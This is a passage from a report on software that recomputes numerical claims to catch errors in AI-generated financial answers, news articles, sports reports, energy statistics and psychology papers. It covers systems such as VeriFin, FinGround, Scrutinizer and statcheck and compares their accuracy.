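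1. A language model reads the question and the relevant parts of the filing, then writes a plan. The plan names the measure, the period, the unit and the parts of the calculation.
2. Ordinary code looks for each part among the tagged facts, and accepts a fact only if its concept, period and unit fit the plan. The code finds $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs.
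3. The system looks for a formula that doesn't depend on the answer. The possible sources are the question, the filing and the registry described earlier. Here one of the filing's declared sums adds the two costs.
4. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true together, receives the two costs, the formula and the model's answer.
5. The system returns "Verified", "Violated" or "Abstain", which correspond to confirmed, contradicted and undecided. It abstains if it can't establish a fact or a formula.

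The sum is 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars, so an answer of 62,151 passes. An answer of 57,467, the previous year's total, fails, and Z3 lists the conflicting conditions.

The allowance for rounding is half the smallest unit the filing reports. Apple reports in millions, so the allowance is $0.5 million. Applied strictly, this rule rejects "$62.2 billion" even though it is rounded correctly. The half-unit rule described earlier would accept it, because that rule bases the allowance on the precision of the printed answer.

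The third step avoids a weakness of AggChecker and CEDAR, which both use the claimed value to help choose a query. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) illustrates what can happen without an independent formula. Its program looked for each answer's figure on the page of the filing that held the evidence, and did not find 638 of them. Many correct answers are calculated rather than copied, so the program accepted any missing figure that it could produce by simple arithmetic from the numbers cited. It accepted 629 of the 638, and 45.8% of those answers were wrong. When there are dozens of numbers to combine, some sum or ratio will match almost any figure.

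### What happened in the trial

*VeriFin* collected answers from six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Fin-o1-8B. The questions came from three datasets. The paper built the 600 questions in XBRLFiling from the annual reports of 28 US companies. It also selected 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, two existing sets of questions about financial documents.

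In all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the system accepted no answer that the researchers knew to be wrong. The benefit depended on which model gave the answers. The table compares the system with a model judge on XBRLFiling; some counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | Qwen3-30B, judge | Qwen3-30B, *VeriFin* | GPT-5.5, judge | GPT-5.5, *VeriFin* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 166 | 304 | 554 | 560 |
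| Wrong answers accepted | 87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers rejected | 202 | 63 | 43 | 37 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 145 | 231 | 2 | 3 |
| Undecided | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For Qwen3-30B, the system accepted 83% more correct answers than the judge did, and none of the 87 wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge seems to have been the same model that gave the answers, and it did not have the tagged facts, so a stronger judge with the full filing might have done better.

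GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong, so a reader who accepted every answer without checking would have been right 99.5% of the time. The system rejected all three wrong answers, but it also rejected 37 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms. The check was more useful for GPT-5.5 on the other two datasets, where the judge accepted 9 wrong answers on FinanceBench and all 31 wrong answers on TAT-DQA.

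The system also rejected many correct answers from weak models. For Qwen2.5-7B on XBRLFiling, it accepted 35 correct answers and rejected 73. Some false rejections came from mistakes in the plan. In one case, the system compared a correct figure for 2025 with the facts for 2026. In another, it treated the value of property after depreciation as the value before depreciation, and subtracted depreciation again. Other false rejections occurred because the answer key and the checker used different criteria, though the paper does not report how many.

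Coverage was at least 97% on XBRLFiling but ranged from 49% to 82% on FinanceBench and from 62% to 80% on TAT-DQA. It was lowest for Qwen2.5-7B on FinanceBench, where the system left 34 of 67 answers undecided and accepted only 10. All 10 were right, but with so few answers the 95% confidence interval for precision is 69% to 100%. For GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, with 560 accepted answers, the interval is 99.3% to 100%.

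The researchers also sent rejected answers back to three of the models. A general request to fix the calculation repaired 7% to 26% of the errors on XBRLFiling. A request that included the conflict Z3 had found repaired 41% to 57% on the first attempt. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different errors. The more detailed request could also include the filed values and the formula, which left the model little to do except the arithmetic, and software that already has both could calculate the total without the model.

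### Does the result hold outside the trial?

XBRLFiling is close to a best case for *VeriFin*. The researchers built its questions from the same declared sums that *VeriFin* consults for formulas, so the filing nearly always contained the right formula. In ordinary reports, a checker could look up most of these subtotals because companies already print them, but it would also have to check figures such as "sales growth without the acquired business", for which no filing declares a sum. FinanceBench has more varied questions, but the registry has 19 entries specifically for that benchmark, so that test also favours the system.

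*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on the Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that the first team had released, adding checks on publication dates, units and the definitions of financial measures. On XBRLFiling, its system rejected 94 of 96 wrong answers, accepted one and left one undecided. It rejected 17 correct answers, compared with 46 in the original trial. The system used plain recomputation instead of Z3 for this dataset, so the method does not seem to depend on the solver.

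On FinanceBench, the new system accepted 4 of 22 wrong answers, though some of the four may have been correct. In one case, the model answered 20.0 and the reference answer was a sentence that gave "approximately $20 billion". Tesseract Academy found another problem with this benchmark, which gives its reference answers in two files. For 15 of the 51 questions that could be compared, the two answers differed by a factor of exactly 100, such as 1.9% in one file and 0.019 in the other. A tester who used the wrong file would mark correct percentages as errors.

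Guan and colleagues then ran a harder test on 357 long answers from financial agents built on five models. The agents had searched company filings and combined several figures, and 190 of their answers were wrong. These counts are again partly calculated from published rates.

| | Model judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 155 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 21 |
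| Correct answers rejected | 12 | 65 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 69 | 135 |
| Undecided | 1 | 67 |

FinVerify let through far fewer errors than the judge, but 23% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. It accepted fewer than half of the correct answers, so a firm that used it would have to review most of them by hand. The comparison also favours FinVerify, because the judge could not see the filing tables that FinVerify used.

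### Where the errors come from

The 190 wrong answers help explain why longer answers are harder to check. Only two resulted from errors in arithmetic, sign or accounting rules. In 145 cases, the agent's evidence was missing, was wrong or did not support the answer, and in 32 the agent used a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. One agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Another correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 for a change in Citibank's pension costs, then reported an increase of $6 million.

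A program that only repeated the agents' arithmetic would therefore have caught about 1% of the errors. To catch the rest, a checker has to find the right inputs itself. The exact shares are uncertain, because a language model classified each error in a single call and no person checked the labels. The team also designed its checks around these 190 errors and then tested those checks on the same answers.

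In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They gave three agents 540 questions and a fixed collection of 2,163 SEC documents. A program then checked whether the digits in each claim matched the source and whether the number was for the company, measure, period, unit and group that the claim described.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
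|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and arithmetic match | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Number refers to the right thing | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| First check passed, second failed | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Claims in the last row made up 68% to 82% of all failing claims. Most are misattributions, but the row also includes figures that an agent calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. The share is also higher because the first check ignores scale, so a claim that confuses thousands with millions fails only the second check and is counted in this row.

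The hardest questions concerned Form 13F, on which large investment managers list the shares they hold. When asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That was the holding of one firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about group totals, fewer than half of each agent's claims referred to the right thing, compared with between 92.5% and 99.3% for ordinary financial statements.

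XBRL tags don't seem to explain this difference, even though the statements have them and the 13F lists do not. The agents read plain text without the tags, and they did about as well on tables of executives' deferred pay, which have no XBRL tags. The 13F questions required rules that aren't printed beside the numbers on the form, such as which affiliated firms belong in a total, and the agents' searches often missed part of the evidence. A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the claims and put the overall share that referred to the right thing at 88.0%, close to the program's 90.6%.

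### Checks with a wider or narrower reach

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks text as well as figures. The system divides an answer into claims of six types and recomputes only the figures that are calculated from others, such as margins, using 47 formulas and inputs from tables in the filing. A small language model judges the other types, so most of the checking is closer to a model judge than to recomputation.

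Derived figures made up 14% of the claims in the main test set, but they had the highest error rate, at 28.4%. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.2% for detecting errors in them. Small errors were harder to detect, and the system caught 71.4% in a separate test of 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth. The match rule may explain some of the misses, because it allows a gap of 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of the value, the system would accept any figure from about 62.1% to 62.7% for a true margin of 62.4%.

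The system also rewrites claims that fail, and 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained new errors. In one example, it replaced a wrong figure for the change in a profit margin with 1.2 percentage points, but the correct figure was 1.1. The test answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the rates may not apply to current models.

*XBRL Validation Pipeline* describes a much narrower check in Agentic FinSearch, a research assistant from the FinGPT project, which builds open-source language models for finance. After the assistant answers a question, the user can click "Validate". The software then identifies the company, measure, period and unit of each supported claim, finds the figures in the filing, and marks the claim "Verified", "Mismatch", "Skipped" or "Not Applicable". The last two count as undecided.

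The live version covers three formulas: gross margin, the ratio of current assets to current liabilities, and the rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity. It has one fiscal 2023 filing each from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. Even the balance sheet rule needs adjusting for Tesla, which may have to buy back some outside investors' stakes and lists them separately from ordinary equity. If the formula has no term for these stakes, the two sides of the balance sheet differ by 0.2% and a correct claim fails the check.

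A figure passes if it is within 0.01% or 0.005 of the expected value, whichever allowance is larger. For $350 billion of assets, the allowance is $35 million, so most figures rounded to the nearest billion would fail. For a margin stored as a fraction, such as 0.441, the 0.005 allowance is half a percentage point, so 44.5% would pass as 44.1%. The documentation contains no accuracy figures. It includes a target of at least 80% coverage on 24 test questions, but any verdict seems to count as coverage, which could include "Skipped".

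Software can also skip the calculation and only check whether the figure appears in the filing. In the Tesseract Academy test, this caught 57.4% of wrong answers when the program searched only the page with the evidence, and 3.6% when it searched the whole filing. A typical filing had 1,270 different numbers and a typical evidence page had 69, so a wrong answer was much less likely to match a number on the page by chance. But the benchmark supplied the page, which a system would have to find first in practice. Even with the right page, more than half of the flags were false alarms.

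### Do financial firms use it?

*Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) introduced KPI-Check, which finds figures in German financial reports that should be the same and compares them. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) estimates that more than 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents occur more than once, and a single document can contain millions of pairs to consider. These tools look for disagreement within a document, so they won't detect a wrong figure that is repeated in every table.

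The closest thing to a measured result from inside a firm is a four-week pilot of FinGround. Twenty-four analysts in equity research and compliance at one financial services firm used it for 1,847 queries about 43 filings. They overruled 6.1% of its warnings and reported 27 errors that it missed, more than half of them in calculated figures. Twenty of the 24 rated it at least 4 out of 5 for practical use. The analysts particularly liked messages that put the source's figure beside the answer's, and said that links to table cells let them check a figure in seconds instead of minutes.

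The pilot had no comparison group, so it does not show that the firm's reports became more accurate or that the analysts saved time overall. The count of missed errors includes only those someone noticed. Guo and colleagues give a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 misses in 1,847 queries would be 1.5%, and they do not explain the difference. They planned to put the system into regular use in the third quarter of 2026.

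No bank, audit firm, data provider or regulator appears to have published how many errors recomputation finds in its everyday AI-written reports. Surveys cover the use of AI in auditing more generally. In a Gartner (2026) webinar poll of 743 audit professionals, 30% used AI for audit testing and 12% for quality assurance reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports that half of the finance leaders in another survey thought AI had improved their latest audit.

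Success in a trial may not carry over to regular use. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested 72 AI configurations against the standards of a regulated firm. It found 57 good enough for a demonstration but only 32 good enough for production, and inaccuracy was the most common reason for failing the production standard. The researchers also recomputed every figure in their own paper with a second program. Recomputation revealed two faults in their code but not an error in an answer key, which they found only because a result looked implausible.

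### How often do AI errors reach clients and boards?

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that errors often get past firms' current checks. The figures from Gaetano at the start of the report come from one by Workiva, which sells reporting software. The company polled 2,272 professionals in finance, risk and sustainability, including 847 top executives, as well as 367 institutional investors (*One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 2026).

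Among the executives, 26% knew of errors that had been released, and they said that internal audits had found them. 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI's output in annual reports without human review, and 45% were very confident. Investors were more wary. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 47% of them actively look for AI errors in company disclosures.

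The second survey comes from Macabacus, which sells tools for making and checking financial models and presentations. *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) describes a survey of the company's own users but does not give the number of replies. The headline overstates the result, because the 62% believed that an error had reached either a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

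Many of the 62% were guessing. According to the release, 46% thought an error had "probably" got through unnoticed. If that is a share of all respondents, only 16% knew of an actual case. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, treats it as a share of the 62%, which would mean about 33% knew of one. Randall also reports that 85% of respondents spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client, and that 25% would like automated checks in the tools they already use.

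Both companies sell products that address the problem they measured, and neither published how many of the errors involved numbers. An invented quotation and a growth rate from the wrong year would count equally as errors, but recomputation could catch only the wrong growth rate.

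## What has recomputation achieved in journalism and official statistics?

Companies tag the figures in their accounts, but news articles rarely come with tagged data. A checker can sometimes recompute a figure without it, because the article may contain all the numbers the calculation needs. The technology news site CNET published some well-known errors in calculations of this kind.

### Compound interest at CNET

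CNET began using AI to write financial explainers in November 2022. One of them, an introduction to compound interest, contained several mistakes, according to Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023). The article told readers that if they put $10,000 into a savings account at 3% a year, they would "earn $10,300" in the first year. The calculation takes two lines:

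balance = 10,000 × 1.03 = 10,300

interest earned = 10,300 − 10,000 = 300

The article gave the balance as the earnings, which made the earnings look 34 times as large. This is a misattribution, and a checker that accepts any number it can calculate from the others in the sentence would miss it. To catch it, the checker has to treat interest earned as excluding the deposit.

The article also said that a $25,000 car loan at 4% costs "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". In fact, borrowers usually owe interest only on what they have yet to repay. Over five years, the term in CNET's later correction, the monthly payment is:

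25,000 × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁶⁰), where *r* = 0.04 ÷ 12

That comes to $460.41. The interest is about $916 in the first year and $118 in the last, for a total of $2,625 instead of $5,000.

Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* printed CNET's full correction, which listed five errors. Three were wrong amounts that code could have caught: the $10,300, a similar figure in the next example, and the monthly payment on a car loan. Another was the claim that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of savings product, compound only once a year. A formula can't test that claim, but Futurism disproved it by finding a bank that compounds daily. The fifth error was confusing two ways of stating an interest rate.

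CNET had said that an editor reviewed every article before publication. After an audit, it corrected 41 of the 77 articles and paused the tool, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Not all of these corrections were for wrong calculations. CNET said that only a "small number" of articles needed substantial correction. The minor problems included incomplete company names, vague wording and, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content*, transposed numbers.

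### Errors in basketball reports

Sports reports are easier to test, because the league publishes detailed statistics for every game. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a way for people to mark the errors in computer-written basketball reports. The researchers recruited three workers online who knew the sport and had passed a test. Each worker read every report, looked up what had happened, and marked each wrong number, name or word. They also marked phrases that were misleading in context and statements they could not check. The researchers kept the errors that most of the workers agreed on.

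Each report took a worker 20 to 30 minutes to check and cost about $30 in total. The 21 reports in the first study had 418 errors, or about 20 each, and 184 of them were wrong numbers. The programs that wrote the reports predate today's chatbots and were far less accurate.

Thomson and Reiter (2021) then ran a competition to find such errors more cheaply and reported the results in *Generation Challenges*. The teams received 60 reports with the errors marked, to use in development, and had to find the 622 errors in another 30. Precision and recall in the table refer to finding errors.

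| Entry | Recall, all errors | Precision, all errors | Recall, wrong numbers | Precision, wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 84.1% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69.1% | 75.6% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52.3% | 49.4% | 69.6% | 41.9% |
| Laval University, software only | 50.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
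| Eurecom | 8.0% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 32.9% |

The entry from Eurecom, a research institute in France, was the closest to recomputation as this report describes it, and it came last. As *Automatic Verification of Data Summaries* (Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti, 2021) explains, the program searched each sentence for words such as "points" and "rebounds" and took the number beside them. It then chose a table, row and column, and decided whether to look up one value or compare two. Finally, it ran the query and compared the result with the text.

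One of their examples is a sentence that says Bradley Beal led the Washington Wizards with a game-high 18 points, five rebounds and seven assists:

| Claim | Row and column | Value in the table | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | Beal, points | 18 | Confirmed |
| Five rebounds | Beal, rebounds | 5 | Confirmed |
| Seven assists | Beal, assists | 4 | Contradicted |
| "Led" and "game-high" | None | None | Not extracted |

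The program missed many claims because it could not identify a player referred to only as "he", so it skipped those sentences. It also could not add up a player's points over the last three games, and it failed on "6-for-13" (six successful shots in 13 attempts) and "double-double". A double-double means ten or more in two of five statistics, so code could have tested it if the program had recognised the term.

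These gaps explain the low recall but not why two-thirds of the program's flags were wrong. Part of the reason may be how the annotators marked errors. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists, but those are Solomon Hill's figures. The annotators chose the correction with the fewest changes, so they would mark one wrong name. A program that looks up Williams would flag three wrong numbers instead. That would probably count as three false alarms and a missed error, even though the program had found a false sentence.

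The best fully automatic entry, from Charles University in Prague and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, also began with the data. It used fixed rules to write simple, correct sentences about each game, then picked the ones most similar to the sentence it was checking. A language model, which could handle varied wording that Eurecom's rules could not, compared them with that sentence and marked the errors.

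No automatic entry found 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield credited with Eric Gordon's statistics |
| Comparison of teams | 26 | A team "out-scoring" its opponent 28–28 |
| "The only other" | 14 | "The only other Net to reach double figures" |
| Data from other games | 11 | An average over earlier games |
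| Group of players | 6 | Players wrongly described as a duo |

Errors in ordinary numbers made up 33% of all errors but only 8% of those that every program missed. All but about 7 of the roughly 200 wrong numbers were caught by at least one program, though with many false alarms. To check the phrase "the only other", a program has to look up every player on the team and read the earlier sentences to see whom the report has already mentioned. Thomson and Reiter expected errors in phrases like this to become a larger share of the total as the programs that write reports stop making simple ones.

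### Experts and software at an energy agency

Eurecom's method came from Scrutinizer, a system in which people confirm the steps that Eurecom's program took alone. Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (*Scrutinizer*, 2020) built it with data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes a yearly report on the world's energy. The 2018 edition had 661 pages and 1,539 statistical claims, and three experts had checked every claim. Checking takes months, partly because the agency starts writing from early estimates and has to update up to 40% of the claims in the first draft when the data change.

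Scrutinizer divides the work as follows:

1. Four classifiers, programs that learn from earlier checks, suggest which tables, rows, columns and formulas a claim needs.
2. An expert confirms the table, row and column, or enters the right one if it is not on the list.
3. The software tries the suggested formulas on those values. If any result is close to the claimed number, it keeps only the queries that match.
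4. The expert looks at the remaining queries and their results and decides whether the claim is right.

Like AggChecker, the system uses the claimed value to choose between queries, but a person has already confirmed the data and sees the formula before giving a verdict.

Seven IEA experts had 20 minutes to check as many claims as they could. The researchers had put errors into about a quarter of the claims. The three experts who used their usual spreadsheets and databases checked 7 claims each on average, while the four who used Scrutinizer checked 23. The Scrutinizer users made a few mistakes, all of them true claims marked as wrong. A majority vote of any three corrected every mistake.

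The trial was small and favoured the software. Karagiannis and colleagues had trained the classifiers on all the agency's checked claims, including the ones in the test. They also tested only claims that used the ten most common formulas, although the report used 413 formulas and at least half of them appeared only once.

A simulation of the whole report dealt with part of this problem, because the classifiers started with no training and learned from each batch of checks. It estimated that three experts would need 1.7 weeks with Scrutinizer and 4.1 weeks without it. The software also put the claims in order, starting with those most useful for training the classifiers and grouping claims from the same section so that experts had less to read. Without this ordering, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 2.1 weeks. The classifiers' suggestions were right only 47% of the time on average, so most of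 the benefit came from giving experts a short list to choose from. But the simulated experts worked at speeds taken from the 20-minute trial, so the simulation is not independent evidence.

About half of the report's claims gave no exact value to compare, and these needed an expert's judgement as well as a calculation. One sentence said that oil use in road transport "scarcely grows" in the 15 years after 2025. Scrutinizer found forecasts of 44.707 million barrels a day for 2025 and 44.903 million for 2040, and calculated:

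(44.903 − 44.707) ÷ (2040 − 2025 + 1) = 0.012 million barrels a day per year

An expert then had to decide whether 0.012 counts as "scarcely". The claim that the market for solar panels had "expanded aggressively" raised the same difficulty, and the researchers note that "aggressive" growth may mean something different in finance or car manufacturing. The formula for the first claim divides by 16, although there are only 15 yearly steps between 2025 and 2040. Dividing by 15 gives 0.013, which makes no difference to that claim, but a system that learns formulas from past checks will repeat any mistakes in them.

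The IEA planned to start using Scrutinizer for its report in the summer of 2020. The published results come only from the trial and the simulation, so they do not show how much time the agency saved in practice.

### When the evidence is text

Fact-checkers often have to work from web pages rather than a database. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this situation. Teams received claims that fact-checking sites had already investigated and a large collection of text from the web. Their software had to find relevant passages and label each claim "true" (confirmed), "false" (contradicted) or "conflicting" (partly true or with mixed evidence).

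One claim was that Ohio's unemployment rate was 7.2%, but over 10% counting people who had stopped looking for work. Code could calculate both rates from the state's labour statistics, but the teams' systems had to find a passage that discussed them and judge whether it supported the claim.

Le, Badache and colleagues (2025), from the LIS laboratory in Marseille, won in all three languages. In *LIS at CheckThat! 2025*, they used one language model to write three questions about each claim, searched for a passage that answered each question, and trained a second model to choose the label. The main score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The last row is calculated from the number of claims with each label.

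| | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 59.54 | 50.34 | 96.15 |
| F1 for true claims | 63.3 | 30.9 | 95.5 |
| F1 for false claims | 82.8 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| F1 for conflicting claims | 32.5 | 27.1 | No such label |
| Macro-F1 for calling every claim false | 25.57 | 30.67 | 36.41 |

The Arabic result looks much better partly because its test had only two labels. But the runner-up in Arabic scored just 63.52, so the winning method must have contributed too. In Spanish, 85% of the claims were false, and the system recognised true claims poorly despite its high score for false ones. The lowest English score in the competition was 25.57, exactly what a program would get by calling every claim false.

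The winning English system was the only one of ten to beat the organisers' earlier baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. Good results in development also did not carry over to the final test. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, trained a small Llama model that scored 94.5 on the validation claims but 42 on the final test. Scores fell less, from about 65 to 43, for versions that read a few selected sentences instead of whole documents, so the model may have learned clues in the full documents that were missing from the test documents.

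The task also had no label for undecided claims. Le and colleagues told their model to answer "false" if the evidence was too weak, so a claim could be judged false just because the search had failed. A checker with a database can instead report that it found no matching entry.

These scores give a rough idea of how well software judges numerical claims without recomputing them. They can't be compared fairly with the results for company accounts, because many of the claims came from politics and social media and were harder to interpret. More than a quarter of the English training claims were about dates or times rather than quantities. The teams also mostly used small models, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

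### Tools that fact-checkers and statistical agencies use

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact uses AI mainly to find claims. *AI tools*, an article about the work of Full Fact and the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, describes two tools. One splits news, broadcasts and parliamentary records into sentences and labels those that contain a claim by type, such as quantity or prediction. The other compares new sentences with claims that fact-checkers have already investigated and alerts them to repeats.

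The charity Full Fact has people, not AI, decide whether a claim is true because it believes no model can do so reliably, according to News Machines, a newsletter about AI in journalism. In 2025, Full Fact had 15 journalists writing fact-checks and was processing more than 300,000 English sentences a day. The software once flagged a newspaper's account of a prostate cancer study. Full Fact contacted the study's author, and the newspaper published a correction.

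The available figures come from Full Fact itself and measure the amount of material processed, not accuracy or how many important claims the software misses. The charity says its staff could consider about 100 claims a day before it had the tool and 100,000 afterwards. The matching tool makes about 10 million comparisons a day and finds a few dozen genuine repeats. Full Fact has also asked thousands of supporters to help train a tool called Stats Checker (*Using coin tossing to make our crowdsourcing more efficient*). Building AI tools was still one of its main activities in June 2026, when it published a report on the state of public information in the UK (Full Fact, 2026).

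The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, uses similar software to find sentences containing statistics in the record of parliamentary debates. Its staff then check them for misuse and decide whether to step in publicly or contact the speaker privately. The regulator says the tools save time and reduce tiring work, but *AI tools* gives no measurements of either.

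These tools check what people say about official statistics. The World Bank's protocol, described earlier, instead checks the figures that a chatbot takes from the bank's own data. It Figures, a small British website, leaves the checking to its readers. By its own account, its software downloads government data and looks for unusual changes, Claude writes a story about them, and the site then publishes it. The site tells readers to verify the figures against the linked data before citing them. Its software already has the data and could recompute most of the figures before publication.

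### Claims without a dataset or a definition

Jo and colleagues could test AggChecker on published articles because they chose articles that identified their data. Politicians often give a number with no source. They may also choose flattering dates, as Giuliani did with adoptions, or leave out the definition behind the number.

In November 2021, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that more people were in work than before the pandemic. His office said he meant employees on company payrolls, which excludes people who work for themselves. *AI tools* gives the figures for both groups:

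| Meaning of "in work" | Before the pandemic | Latest figure at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees on payrolls | 29.0 million | 29.3 million | Confirmed |
| Everyone in paid work | About 33 million | 32.5 million | Contradicted |

Both sets of figures are official, and the calculation is a single subtraction. A program that searched for data to support the claim would find the payroll figures and confirm the claim. Full Fact decided that "people in work" ordinarily means everyone in paid work and asked for a correction. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation agreed and wrote to the prime minister's office in February 2022 that the claim was incorrect.

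Johnson repeated the claim at least three times in the following weeks, and other members of his party used it too. By March 2023, Full Fact's software had found 27 repeats. It could recognise them automatically because a person had already decided what the words meant and which dataset to use.

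## What has recomputation achieved in science?

Researchers were using software to check one another's figures years before language models began to write papers. Scientific papers suit this kind of check because many of their numbers depend on each other, so software can sometimes prove a figure wrong without the data, as with CNET's compound interest error.

A check on a scientific paper can establish three different things:

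| What the check establishes | How it works | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The number is possible | Compare it with other numbers in the paper | Nobody may have measured it |
| A rerun reproduces the number | Run the code again on the same data | The code may not carry out the experiment described |
| The conclusion follows from the number | Assess the reasoning | The number itself |

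### Recalculating p-values

Psychologists report many results in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Here 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants. The test statistic, 2.0, measures the size of an effect relative to random variation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so software can recalculate it.

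In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) checked published p-values with a free program called statcheck. It searches an article for results in the standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. In one example, a test statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which is too high to match the printed one. But the 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, so the p-value could be anywhere from .0498 to .0613, and statcheck accepts the result. This applies the half-unit rule to an input to the calculation instead of its result.

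The program labels a mismatch an "inconsistency", or a "gross inconsistency" if it changes whether the result is statistically significant. Both correspond to a contradicted verdict. Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it could read results in 16,695 of them.

| | Inconsistent | Grossly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 258,105 p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
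| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

Only about a tenth of the p-values had a mismatch, but half of the articles had at least one, because an article typically had 11 p-values. Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Some researchers may have rounded down on purpose, or checked welcome results less carefully. Journals may also have preferred to publish significant results, including mistaken ones. We can't tell from the data which of these explanations are right.

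A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001" is grossly inconsistent, but the p-value would be right if the writer had misplaced the decimal point in 12.03. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article in which all 15 test results were inconsistent. One had 120 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 9.8 and a p-value of .002, but statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. With one degree of freedom, the p-value would be .002, so the writers may have printed the number of participants where the degrees of freedom belonged. The researchers excluded this article, and 67 of the other 173 (39%) had at least one inconsistency.

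### Disputed flags

To test statcheck, Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier study in which people had checked 49 articles by hand. The program read 67.5% of the results that people had found. It flagged 7.2% of the p-values it read, while the human checkers had judged 4.3% of theirs inconsistent. Two disagreements explain nearly all of the difference:

- The program flagged 11 results printed as "p = .000", because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The human checkers accepted these as rounding.
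- It flagged another 11 results that researchers had adjusted for multiple testing. A researcher who runs many tests will find some significant results by chance, and a common remedy is to raise each p-value. The adjusted value is correct, but it no longer matches the test statistic.

Without these 22 results, statcheck would have flagged 4.4%. Nuijten and colleagues argue that adjustments are too rare to distort their overall results, since only 96 of the 30,717 articles mention "Bonferroni", the best-known method. But adjustments caused 11 of the 56 flags in the hand-checked articles, so a search for that word may miss many of them. Even if false alarms barely change an average over 250,000 results, they still matter to the researchers who receive them.

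Some of statcheck's rules can instead make it miss errors. A one-sided, or one-tailed, test checks for an effect in only one direction, which halves the p-value. If an article mentions "one-tailed" anywhere, statcheck accepts any p-value that would be right for a one-sided test, even if the test was two-sided.

*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that, in validation studies, statcheck caught more than 83% of errors and passed more than 96% of correct results. If 100 of 1,000 p-values were wrong, the program would raise 83 correct flags and 36 false ones at those minimum rates, so about three in ten flags would be false alarms.

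Many correct flags are also trivial. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports that 12 of 36 results from one type of test were inconsistent, but none grossly so. Most of the inconsistencies seemed to come from rounding (such as .411 for .410), typing mistakes, or printing ".000".

An article may also have no flags because the program could hardly read it. For *Statistical heartburn*, researchers re-examined four papers about pizza from a food laboratory at Cornell University. The program found no errors in them, but it had missed most of the tests because it doesn't search tables and reads only results in the standard format. The researchers therefore recalculated the test statistics from each group's size, mean and spread, and accepted any reported value within the range that rounding would allow.

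### Means that cannot exist

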